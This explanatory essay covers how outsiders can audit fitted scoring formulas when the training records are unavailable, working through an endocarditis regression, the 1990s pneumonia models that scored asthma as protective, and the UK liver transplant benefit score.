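# Auditing a learned decision framework when its training cases are inaccessible

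## What a learned weighting is and what an audit of it can ask

A learned weighting is a rule that scores a case using numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to past cases. Lenders use such rules to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will survive, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Some are formulas with three or four weights that a person could calculate by hand, while a large neural network has billions of weights. The past cases are the rule's training cases, and the result recorded for each one (died, repaid, committed fraud) is its outcome label.

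An audit is an investigation by someone other than the builder into what such a rule does, how well it does it, or why. Auditors often have to work without the training cases, which may be secret, private or lost, and sometimes without the weights as well. The result is a partial audit. How much it can establish depends on what the auditor wants to know and which pieces are still available. Both points are easiest to see in a very small rule.

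### A score with two factors

*Understanding logistic regression analysis* (Sperandei, 2014) uses 520 fictional patients with endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. Of these, 400 received a standard treatment and 120 a new one. There were 337 patients aged 30 to 45 and 183 aged 46 to 60. In total, 169 patients died. The aim is a formula that uses a patient's age group and treatment to calculate the probability of death.

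Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, does not add up probabilities directly, since a sum could run past 1. It adds up log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, and a probability of 0.5 to odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds can take any value, positive or negative, which makes it safe to build by addition. For these patients the fitted formula is:

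log-odds of death = −2.121 + 0.454 (if younger) + 1.333 (if on the standard treatment)

An older patient on the new treatment gets neither addition. Raising e to the power −2.121 gives odds of 0.12, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.11. For an older patient on the standard treatment the formula adds 1.333 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.333, or 3.79. The odds become 0.45 and the probability 0.31. (The odds have risen 3.79 times and the probability rather less than three times, a difference that trips up many readers of medical papers.)

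| Group | Patients | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of death | Deaths predicted | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, new treatment | 40 | −2.121 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 4.3 | 6 |
| Younger, new treatment | 80 | −1.667 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 12.7 | 11 |
| Older, standard treatment | 143 | −0.788 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 44.7 | 43 |
| Younger, standard treatment | 257 | −0.334 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 107.2 | 109 |

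Fitting finds the three weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Any trial set of weights gives each patient a probability of death, p. The computer takes p for each patient who died and 1 − p for each who survived, multiplies the 520 results together, and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as possible. The derivatives are zero at that point, which implies that total predicted deaths equal total recorded deaths for each treatment and each age group. The last two columns of the table therefore have matching totals for these groups, even though they differ in every row. On the new treatment, for example, the predicted 4.3 and 12.7 add up to 17, as do the recorded 6 and 11.

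### What fitting discards

For fixed group sizes, the weights depend only on those totals. Suppose that the 17 deaths on the new treatment had all been among the 40 older patients, and that 32 older and 120 younger patients had died on the standard treatment. The totals would be unchanged, so the fitted weights and their standard errors would be exactly the same. But 43% of older patients would now die on the new treatment, against 22% on the standard one, while the formula would still put their risk at 11% on the new treatment and 31% on the standard one. Someone who has only the formula cannot tell which of the two sets of cases it was fitted to.

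Sperandei's actual counts are milder. The standard treatment multiplies the odds of death by 4.62 among younger patients and by 2.44 among older ones, but the formula uses 3.79 for both. A builder who suspected that the effect differed by age could add a fourth weight for the combination of age and treatment. The builder needs the cases to make that decision, and a reader who has only the finished formula can't check whether leaving the weight out was reasonable.

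Scores fitted to real people lose more than this. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes one for graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. It used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how highly the faculty would later rate the student. The department had admitted all 111 students in the sample, so the applicants it rejected had no influence on the weights. Admitted students with poor grades presumably had other strengths, so the weight on grades reflects an unusual selection of people with poor grades. The sample also left out students who had quit for non-academic reasons (Dawes mentions psychosis and marriage).

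An auditor can't tell from the three weights how the outcome label was produced or what it failed to measure. Faculty members rated only the students they felt comfortable rating. Students who dropped out in academic difficulty got a 1 on the same scale that gave outstanding students a 5. Dawes suggests that an admissions committee would want to predict something like "professional self-actualization" decades later, but nobody had a measure of that.

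They also don't show how people's treatment of the cases affected the outcomes. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain diners to tip poorly, serves them less attentively and gets a smaller tip as a result. A score fitted to that waiter's records would also rate those diners as poor tippers, and it would predict well. In medicine the effect can be the opposite. Doctors work hardest on the patients who worry them, so a real danger can look harmless in the records, as asthma did in the data used to train a pneumonia model in the 1990s.

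### Where fitted weights came from, and how little they may matter

Psychologists argued about formulas of this kind long before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a trained person weighs up a case mentally, with statistical prediction, in which an equation or a table combines the information. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinician or better. In one of these studies, a clerk with a two-factor equation predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen about as well as counselors who had interviewed each student and had much thicker files.

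Meehl acknowledged the limits of this evidence. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and some researchers had tested an equation on the same people they had fitted it to. Later work mostly supported him. His 1996 preface cites a review of 136 studies in which clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent.

This was mostly not a victory for fitted weights. Of the fifteen studies that combined several factors, only seven used weights fitted by efficient methods. In the other eight, the researchers set the weights by judgment or some cruder method. One of those eight, on 1,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons, simply counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable to each man.

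Dawes took up this point 25 years later with the Oregon students. He measured each method by its correlation with the later faculty ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated .19 with the ratings, though only 23 students could be used for that comparison. Weights fitted to half the sample and tested on students not used in the fitting reached .38. Equal weights reached .48. Equal weighting makes sense only after standardizing, which rescales each factor so that a typical difference between people counts the same on all of them. Even random weights, with only their plus or minus signs chosen beforehand, averaged .39.

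Fitted weights predict better than equal weights when there are enough cases. In a sample of 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality test, predictions from fitted weights correlated .46 with the later diagnosis, compared with .34 for equal weights. Dawes puts the threshold at around 15 or 20 cases per factor. Half the Oregon sample has about 18 cases per factor, and the psychiatric sample has 78.

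Equal weights do so well because changing the weights near their best values changes the output very little, which Dawes, borrowing a phrase, calls a "flat maximum." For example, if two factors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, a rule that counts the first double and a rule that counts the second double produce scores that still correlate at .80. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence for the particular weights that produced them, since quite different weights might have predicted nearly as well.

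The main consequence for an auditor is that a weight doesn't measure how important a factor is, because its size depends partly on how the factors are coded. Sperandei refits the endocarditis score to the same patients and treatments, with age in years instead of two age groups. The weight on age becomes −0.294 per year, which would be −2.94 if age were measured in decades. The weight on the standard treatment also changes, from 1.333 to 2.229, so it multiplies the odds of death by about 9.3 instead of 3.8.

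Correlated factors also split the weight between them. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, simulated 400 patients on mechanical heart and lung support after surgery, and made kidney disease more common among the older ones. When kidney disease is the only factor in the formula, it multiplies the odds of death by 2.03. Adding age, sex and the reason for the support lowers that figure to 1.42. They also warn against putting two highly correlated measures of illness severity into one formula. Each measure then gets too little weight even if severity matters a good deal, so someone who sees only the formula might well conclude that severity hardly matters.

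### Three questions and what each one needs

An auditor may want to know what a rule computes, how well it predicts, or why it has its particular weights. These questions are easy to confuse, and they require different evidence.

An auditor who has a rule's weights, the form of its formula and the way the builder coded each factor can work out exactly what the rule computes. Without the weights, the auditor may still have black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts. For a simple rule, black-box access can be nearly as good as having the weights. For example, three queries to the endocarditis score return rounded answers of 11%, 16% and 31%. Converting these to log-odds and subtracting gives weights of about 0.43 and 1.29, close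 to the true values of 0.454 and 1.333. This method requires knowing that the rule is a sum. If each combination of 20 yes-or-no factors could have its own score, the auditor would have to try more than a million inputs.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training cases can produce many different models, depending on the builder's other choices, so an auditor who had only the cases could not say how the finished rule behaves.

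An auditor can measure how well a rule predicts without seeing its weights, using the rule's outputs on new cases and the outcomes of those cases. Training cases are a poor substitute because the computer chose the weights to fit them. For the Oregon students, predictions from the best-fitting weights correlated .54 with the ratings of those same students, while predictions from fitted weights correlated .38 with the ratings of students not used in the fitting. External validation is a stricter test that uses new cases from a different setting, such as another hospital. Even a good result there shows only that the rule predicts the outcome label. The auditor still has to judge whether the label is worth predicting, as the faculty ratings illustrate.

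The hard question is why a rule has its weights. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish describing a model's rules from explaining why the rules are what they are, and argue that the explanation has to come from the process of development. Part of the explanation lies in who was among the training cases and what happened to them, and the rest lies in the builder's choices. A lender might fit a credit score to predict default or to predict profit per applicant, and will get different weights. It also decides which data to collect, how to label examples and what to do with outliers. So even an auditor with every training case would want the documents that record these choices.

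Where both are missing, people tend to supply a reason from intuition. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. One possible explanation is that these employees take initiative. That might be true, or the link might be a coincidence, and the weight would look the same either way. Selbst and Barocas also recall a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing about it, they disagreed over which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up, and the explanation would have convinced them equally well with the animals swapped.

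| Question | Weights | Outputs | Training cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule compute? | Enough, with the formula and the coding | A substitute, if the auditor chooses the inputs | Unnecessary | Unnecessary; invented inputs will do |
| How well does it predict? | Unnecessary | Essential | Misleading as a test | Essential, with their outcomes |
| Why does it have these weights? | Essential | Not enough | Essential, with a record of the builder's choices | Useful for testing guesses |

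The usual names for kinds of access do not match these columns exactly. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box access" to mean black-box access plus the weights and internal computations, and classes data, code and documentation as "outside-the-box access". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. Calling an audit "white-box" therefore does not establish whether anyone saw the training cases. The narrower sense, which covers only the weights and internal workings, is more useful when the cases are inaccessible.

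### Why the training cases are out of reach

Commercial secrecy is the most familiar obstacle. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says AI companies are growing more restrictive about their data and model designs as more of them compete. The law often allows this secrecy. For example, Cen and Alur quote California's consumer privacy statute, which lets a business leave trade secrets out of a risk assessment it must submit.

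Privacy is a separate obstacle that can prevent even a willing builder from sharing training cases. When the decisions are about people, these cases are records such as medical files, loan histories and benefit claims, and most of the people in them never agreed to let an outsider read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and proposes secure facilities and confidentiality duties so that auditors can examine sensitive material without removing it. Secrecy and privacy are barriers that someone has the power to lift, at least for a vetted auditor, though how far they should do so is disputed.

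Hospitals and public agencies destroy records when retention periods run out, and companies may lose theirs when they close or change systems. A formula may stay in use long after the records it was learned from are permanently gone.

Even an auditor with full permission to examine the training data of the largest language models could not read all of it. Developers train these models on trillions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. The auditor has to sample the data or search it by machine, and needs some idea beforehand of what to look for.

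## A pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

The researchers who built a set of pneumonia models in Pittsburgh in the 1990s had every training case and could read the weights or rules of several of the models. When some of the models scored patients with asthma as less likely to die, doctors supplied the explanation, which was not in the cases or the weights.

### Eight models of the same patients

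*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. Their records covered 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Each patient was described by 46 factors, such as age, past illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

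These records covered only inpatients, so they did not show how people fare at home. None of the 46 factors described the treatment a patient received. The outcome label was death in hospital within 60 days, so someone who went home and died the next day counted as a survivor.

The methods ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with about 600 weights. To compare them, Cooper and colleagues took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. Among the safest 30% or so, fewer than 1.5% had died for every model. For any share from 10% to 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that showing a real difference between logistic regression and any of the other methods would take at least 27,000 test cases, and usually far more.

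One of the eight methods was a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. One set of rules labeled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them had died, which is the 1% death rate the project's clinicians were aiming for. But this test would count a low-risk label as correct even if the patient survived only because of intensive care, so it could not reveal that sending such a patient home would be a mistake.

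Neither paper reports what the program learned about asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had worked on the original study, reports the program's rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule at the next meeting. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably noticed trouble with their breathing sooner than other people, sought help earlier, and went straight into the hospital, perhaps even into intensive care, where they got aggressive treatment.

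The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They reasoned that if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. They knew several ways to fix that, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that someone could change. It was only slightly less accurate than the network on these records, though Caruana and colleagues say the neural network was much more accurate on another pneumonia dataset.

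### How an additive model shows its terms

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a newer kind of additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up contributions to the log-odds, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The computer fits each curve to the training cases and then shifts it so that its average over those cases is zero. A positive value therefore means more risk than average, and a negative value means less. Because the model only adds these values together, a reader can see from a factor's graph what that factor contributes to any patient's score.

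For example, the baseline is about −2.2, which is a 10% chance of death. Age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If every other term is zero, a 40-year-old's total is −2.47, or an 8% chance of death, and an 86-year-old's is −1.85, or 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the older patient's total to about −0.85, or 30%. The full model also has ten terms for pairs of factors, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as heat maps.

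This readability did not reduce accuracy. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model with pairs reached 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read.

The graph for asthma again showed lower risk for patients who had it. Caruana and colleagues note that an expert could delete this term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspected the same cause but wanted further investigation before changing anything.

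The asthma term accurately summarized the records, in which patients with asthma died less often under the care hospitals were giving them. Caruana notes that an insurer predicting its future costs would want a model that includes this pattern. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the score to decide whom to admit, because the hospital may then deny patients with asthma the treatment that kept their death rate low.

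### One weight, two histories

An example with invented numbers shows why the weight isn't enough to decide what a hospital should do. Suppose the records cover 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, of whom 5% died, and 9,000 without it, of whom 10% died. The odds of death are 0.053 with asthma and 0.111 without it. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.474, and its natural logarithm, −0.75, is the weight in a formula with asthma as its only factor.

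In one possible history, asthma made pneumonia much more dangerous. Doctors knew this and put all 1,000 patients with asthma into intensive care, which cut their death rate from 20% to 5%. In another, asthma didn't affect how dangerous pneumonia was, and the same patients got ordinary care. Their cases were milder because people with asthma went to the hospital at the first sign of trouble, and their death rate would have been 5% whether they were treated there or stayed home. For simplicity, suppose that patients without asthma would also have done as well at home as in the hospital.

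| Invented example | Intensive-care history | Mild-case history |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths, asthma | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Recorded deaths, no asthma | 900 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Fitted weight on asthma | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Deaths if the asthma patients had stayed home | 200 | 50 |
| Weight that would predict deaths at home | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Best policy for similar patients | Admit to intensive care | Treat at home |

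Sending the asthma patients home would cause 150 deaths in the intensive-care history and none in the mild-case history. More cases of the same kind would not help distinguish the two histories, because even a million would only make the −0.75 estimate more precise. Testing the model on new patients would not help either if their hospitals treated asthma in the same way.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their project had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying when treated in the hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This holds if the asthma patients survived because their cases were mild, but not if they survived because they received intensive care. Ambrosino and colleagues stated much the same assumption and planned to check it against records that included outpatients.

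Real records can be just as ambiguous. In *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) used data on all Swiss hospital stays from 2002 to 2010. They compared 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, matched by age, sex and month of admission. In the asthma group 1.4% died, compared with 4.8% of the others, which corresponds to a weight of about −1.27 for asthma. They suggest that family doctors may send patients with asthma to the hospital sooner, patients may seek help earlier, and hospital staff may watch them more closely. Inhaled steroids, which many people take for asthma, might also reduce the damage to the lungs. The database did not record medication, intensive care or the severity of the pneumonia, so they could not test these explanations directly.

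Dusemund and colleagues indirectly tested whether early attention explained the low death rate among patients with asthma. Patients with heart failure are also likely to be alert to breathlessness and under close medical supervision, so if the explanation were right, early attention should protect them too. Instead, 12.5% of them died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls. The researchers took this as evidence against the explanation, but acknowledged that doctors may mistake pneumonia for heart trouble in these patients and treat it late.

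Asthma itself may also be protective. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* describes a study of US hospital patients with pneumonia and other infections, which began from the hypothesis that heightened immune responses in asthma clear germs faster. However, the pattern doesn't appear everywhere. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues followed 4,079 pneumonia patients and found that the 139 with asthma were on average nine years younger than the rest. Their mortality was similar to the other patients', though in a group of 139, a single death changes the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

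### Why a weight is not an effect

It is easy to mistake a list of weights for a list of causes and their strengths. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named one version of this mistake after the second table in many medical papers, which prints all the weights from one formula side by side as if they had the same meaning.

Their example is a formula that predicts stroke from HIV infection, smoking and age. Suppose age affects smoking, both affect the chance of getting HIV, and all three affect the risk of stroke. To estimate HIV's effect, a researcher must include smoking and age, or the weight on HIV will include some of their effects. With both in the formula, the weight on HIV measures its total effect on the log-odds of stroke. The weight on smoking measures only part of smoking's effect, because it leaves out any harm smoking does by making HIV infection more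 likely. The weight on age leaves out any effect age has through smoking and HIV.

The problem gets worse if something unmeasured, such as stress, affects both smoking and stroke. This is confounding, where something connected with both a factor and an outcome produces a link between them. The weight on HIV is still correct, but the weight on smoking now includes some of the effect of stress. The weight on age also becomes misleading, because the formula compares people who smoke the same amount. If age and stress both lead people to smoke more, then among people who smoke equally, the older ones will tend to be less stressed. The weight on age then includes some of the benefit of being less stressed.

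So the same formula can contain one weight with a sound causal meaning and two without. A reader can't tell which is which from the formula alone, because that requires knowing what causes what. The pneumonia researchers chose their 46 factors because they might predict death, and didn't try to isolate the effect of any of them. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs as causal effects.

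Even a correct estimate of asthma's total effect could mislead. In the intensive-care history, asthma leads doctors to give intensive care, which prevents deaths, so asthma's total effect on the death rate is negative as hospitals then operated. An admission decision depends instead on what Westreich and Greenland call a controlled direct effect, which here is the effect of asthma when treatment is held fixed. In the invented example, that effect is +0.81 without intensive care.

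### What could tell the histories apart

The obvious first step is to check the treatment records. If patients with asthma rarely went into intensive care, the intensive-care explanation would be hard to believe. If some did and some did not, a researcher could compare the two groups' death rates, but only among patients who were equally ill on arrival. Doctors send their sickest patients to intensive care, so a crude comparison could easily make it look deadly. If every patient with asthma went there, the records would contain no asthma patients treated elsewhere to compare them with.

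A trial would give the clearest answer. Cooper and colleagues rejected randomly assigning patients to the hospital or to home as unethical, because some severely ill people would be treated at home. They proposed giving the model to a random selection of clinicians instead. If those clinicians treated more patients at home than the others, and their patients did at least as well, that would support using the model. But this trial would test the whole model, and there might be too few patients with asthma to affect the overall result much, so the asthma weight would need to be fixed before the trial began.

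The Pittsburgh team relied on expert knowledge, which was quick and easy to get but less certain than later retellings suggest. The doctors said asthma patients "probably" did better because they were treated aggressively and sought help early. Aggressive treatment fits the explanation that intensive care lowered their risk, while seeking help early fits, at least partly, the explanation that their cases were milder. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues were writing that these patients usually went directly to intensive care and that the care had lowered their risk, but they gave no figures on treatment.

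The doctors' judgment was still enough to justify ignoring the weight. In the invented example, wrongly sending 1,000 patients with asthma home leads to 150 deaths, while wrongly admitting them costs money, causes discomfort and exposes them to some risk of catching an infection in the hospital. A hospital could therefore prefer to admit them without being sure of the intensive-care history.

### How far readable models help

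Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, argues that human experts must be able to understand and edit a model before a hospital uses it. The asthma case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a danger that accuracy tests miss. But the asthma rule was easy to catch because, as Caruana remarks, nobody needs medical training to question it.

A weight with the expected sign gets much less scrutiny. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12% of pneumonia patients with kidney failure die, compared with 10% of the others, and that 30% of those with kidney failure would die without the extra care they receive. The fitted weight is +0.20, but the weight needed for an admission decision is +1.35. This is the same problem as with asthma and nearly as large, but a doctor would expect kidney failure to raise the risk and would probably move on to the next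 factor. A language model asked to flag odd effects would have no reason to flag this one either.

Readers can also explain away the oddities they do notice. In the additive model, cancer added the most risk for the youngest adults, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to differences between childhood and adult cancers. Predicted risk also jumped slightly at age 67, and they wondered whether retirement had changed people's health insurance or their willingness to seek care. These guesses are reasonable, and Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that details like the jump might come from overfitting or unmeasured factors. But a plausible story can make a reader stop looking, as in Selbst and Barocas's example of job applicants' web browsers.

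Editing a weight is also difficult because the editor has to choose a new number. Setting the asthma term to zero would treat patients with asthma as having average risk, which is still far too low in the intensive-care history. The editor can't estimate the correct weight, +0.81, from the records because they include no patients with asthma who went without intensive care. In the mild-case history, the original weight was right, and raising it would put people in the hospital for no benefit.

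Leaving asthma out of the model is not a solution either, and Caruana advises against it. Refitting the model without asthma can shift part of the pattern to related factors such as wheezing, and a slightly low weight on wheezing is much harder to recognize as a problem.

Even in a readable model, the graph labeled "asthma" may not show everything that asthma contributes. Caruana notes in his slides that weight can move between a single-factor term and a pair term without changing any prediction. The pneumonia data allow a similar shift, because Cooper and colleagues list ten diseases, including asthma, and a separate factor that counts how many of the ten a patient has. Adding 0.3 to the term for each disease and subtracting 0.3 per disease from the term for the count would leave every patient's score unchanged, but it could make a modestly negative asthma term positive.

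## The UK liver score: a published formula fitted to closed records

NHS Blood and Transplant, a UK public body, decides which patients to offer livers from deceased donors. Since March 2018 it has ranked most adults on the waiting list with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. It has published the factors in the formula, tables of its weights and papers on how its statisticians built it, but not the patient records they used. Outsiders could therefore calculate scores but not check them against the training cases. By calculating scores, they found two problems, one with cancer and one with age.

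### Two forecasts and a subtraction

A working group set up in 2013 compared several ways of offering livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by benefit, meaning how much longer each would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant.

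This takes two models. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, statisticians fitted the first to data on 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and the second to data on 3,484 transplants from the same years. Besides deaths, the waiting-list model counts patients whom doctors removed from the list because their condition had deteriorated, and the transplant model counts failure of the new liver even if the patient survived.

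Both models use Cox regression, a standard method for data on survival times. It starts from a baseline curve, which gives a reference patient's chance of still being alive on each day. For any other patient, each factor multiplies the risk of dying by a number called a hazard ratio. Multiplying all the ratios together gives a relative risk, r, and then:

chance of surviving to day t = (reference patient's chance)^r

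If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, a patient with twice the risk has a chance of 0.8², or 64%. Adding up the daily chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period, which cannot exceed 1,826. The score is a subtraction:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

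The original version used 28 variables. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 of them for the recipient and seven for the donor. The current policy lists 16 for the recipient and six for the donor. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores every eligible patient of suitable weight and blood group to five decimal places, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

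Some livers bypass the score. Patients in immediate danger come first, and a random tenth of the livers that reach the main adult list go to people with less common conditions, in order of waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, rather than from brain-dead donors, go to a transplant center, which chooses the recipient.

### Why reading the tables was not enough

The methods paper prints a hazard ratio for every factor, but the score is harder to inspect than the additive pneumonia model because the effect of one factor can depend on another. In the original waiting-list model, hepatitis B has a hazard ratio of 23.66 compared with alcohol-related liver disease. But for patients with hepatitis B, the formula also multiplies the risk by 0.47 for each unit of the logarithm of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. At a typical bilirubin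 level of 57, the logarithm is 4.04, and 0.47 to that power is about 0.047. Multiplying 23.66 by 0.047 gives about 1.1, so a typical patient with hepatitis B has only slightly more risk than one with alcohol-related liver disease. The paper warns against interpreting such ratios separately.

Age is harder still. The same model uses both age and age squared, with printed hazard ratios of 0.85 and 1.00. A ratio of 1.00 normally means no effect, but going from 30 to 60 raises the square of age by 2,700, and ratios of 1.001 and 1.003 would both round to 1.00. If the formula takes age in plain years, the first would make a 60-year-old's risk about a ninth of a 30-year-old's, and the second would make it 25 times as high. (The tables also contain at least one apparent slip. In the waiting-list model recommended in 2021, the labels for bilirubin and creatinine seem to have changed places.)

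The score had no single weight for liver cancer because the statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without it, each with its own baseline curve. A hazard ratio in one model compares a patient only with that model's reference patient, so a reader could not tell from the ratios which group the score favored.

### The same patient with and without cancer

An auditor can test the formula without the closed records by using altered cases. The auditor enters a patient's details into a working copy of the formula, then changes one answer and compares the two results. Because only that answer has changed, any difference must come from how the formula treats it.

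*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and Harrison, examined how the score treated patients with cancer. According to the summary by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the letter found that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. That longer prediction reduces the patient's calculated benefit from a transplant and lowers their place in the ranking. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer.

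NHS Blood and Transplant had noticed the shortage of offers before the letter appeared. Its May 2020 progress paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, records that the scheme's monitoring committee had raised the matter and that the Liver Advisory Group, which sets the policy, had agreed in November 2019 to review it. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the letter, sat on the working unit that carried out the review, so the audit was not entirely external.

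The unit's statisticians replayed allocation from April 2018 to March 2019, using 1,194 real patients on the list. A companion paper to the 2021 methods paper, also called NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports the results. Patients with cancer made up 21% of the list, but the existing score ranked one of them first for only 26 of 556 livers, or 5%. They actually received 12% of the livers that year, probably because surgeons declined many offers for the patients ranked higher. The unit recommended a new version, fitted to records up to 2016, which gave cancer patients 15% of the livers in the replay. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* dates the update to October 4, 2022, five months before the letter was published.

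A reply in *The Lancet* later in 2023 defended the score. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues attributes the reply to Raj and colleagues and summarizes its clinical argument that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, an American study, independently supports the idea that cancer patients gain less on average. It put both groups into a single model, and over five years most patients with cancer gained less than most patients without it. But the study attributed the difference mainly to liver function. The letter's comparison held the blood tests constant, so a healthier liver cannot fully explain the letter's result.

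A better explanation may be that patients with identical entries in the formula differ in other ways. Someone with cancer can join the list while their liver still works fairly well. Someone without cancer whose blood tests look equally good is probably listed for another reason, such as fluid in the abdomen (ascites) or confusion caused by liver failure. The waiting-list model includes neither complication. In the records behind the updated transplant model, 60% of patients without cancer had ascites, compared with 27% of those with cancer. Like the asthma weight, the forecast could then be roughly right for the two groups as they existed but absurd as an account of what cancer does to a patient.

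### Five counted years

The problem with age arises partly because the score ignores everything after the fifth year. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up was not readily available. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page says the scheme should increase the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers. Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target, which is what the formula predicts, and the construct, which is what its users care about.

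To illustrate the effect, suppose a 30-year-old would live another four years on average without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 60-year-old would live one year without and 15 with. If a patient has a constant risk of dying and a life expectancy of L years, their expected time alive within the next five years is L × (1 − e^(−5/L)) years.

| Invented example | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
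| Life expectancy with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Life expectancy without | 4 years | 1 year |
| Gain over a lifetime | 31 years | 14 years |
| Counted years with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Counted years without | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Counted gain | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Score | 659 | 1,190 |

The 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years, but the 60-year-old gets the liver.

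A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began, in a submission quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The group objected that the cap undervalues the gain for younger patients and that the proposal did not account for the greater number of years lost when a young person dies. Narayanan and colleagues add that a 2024 paper by the developers discusses the cap among the score's limitations but does not mention its effect on younger patients.

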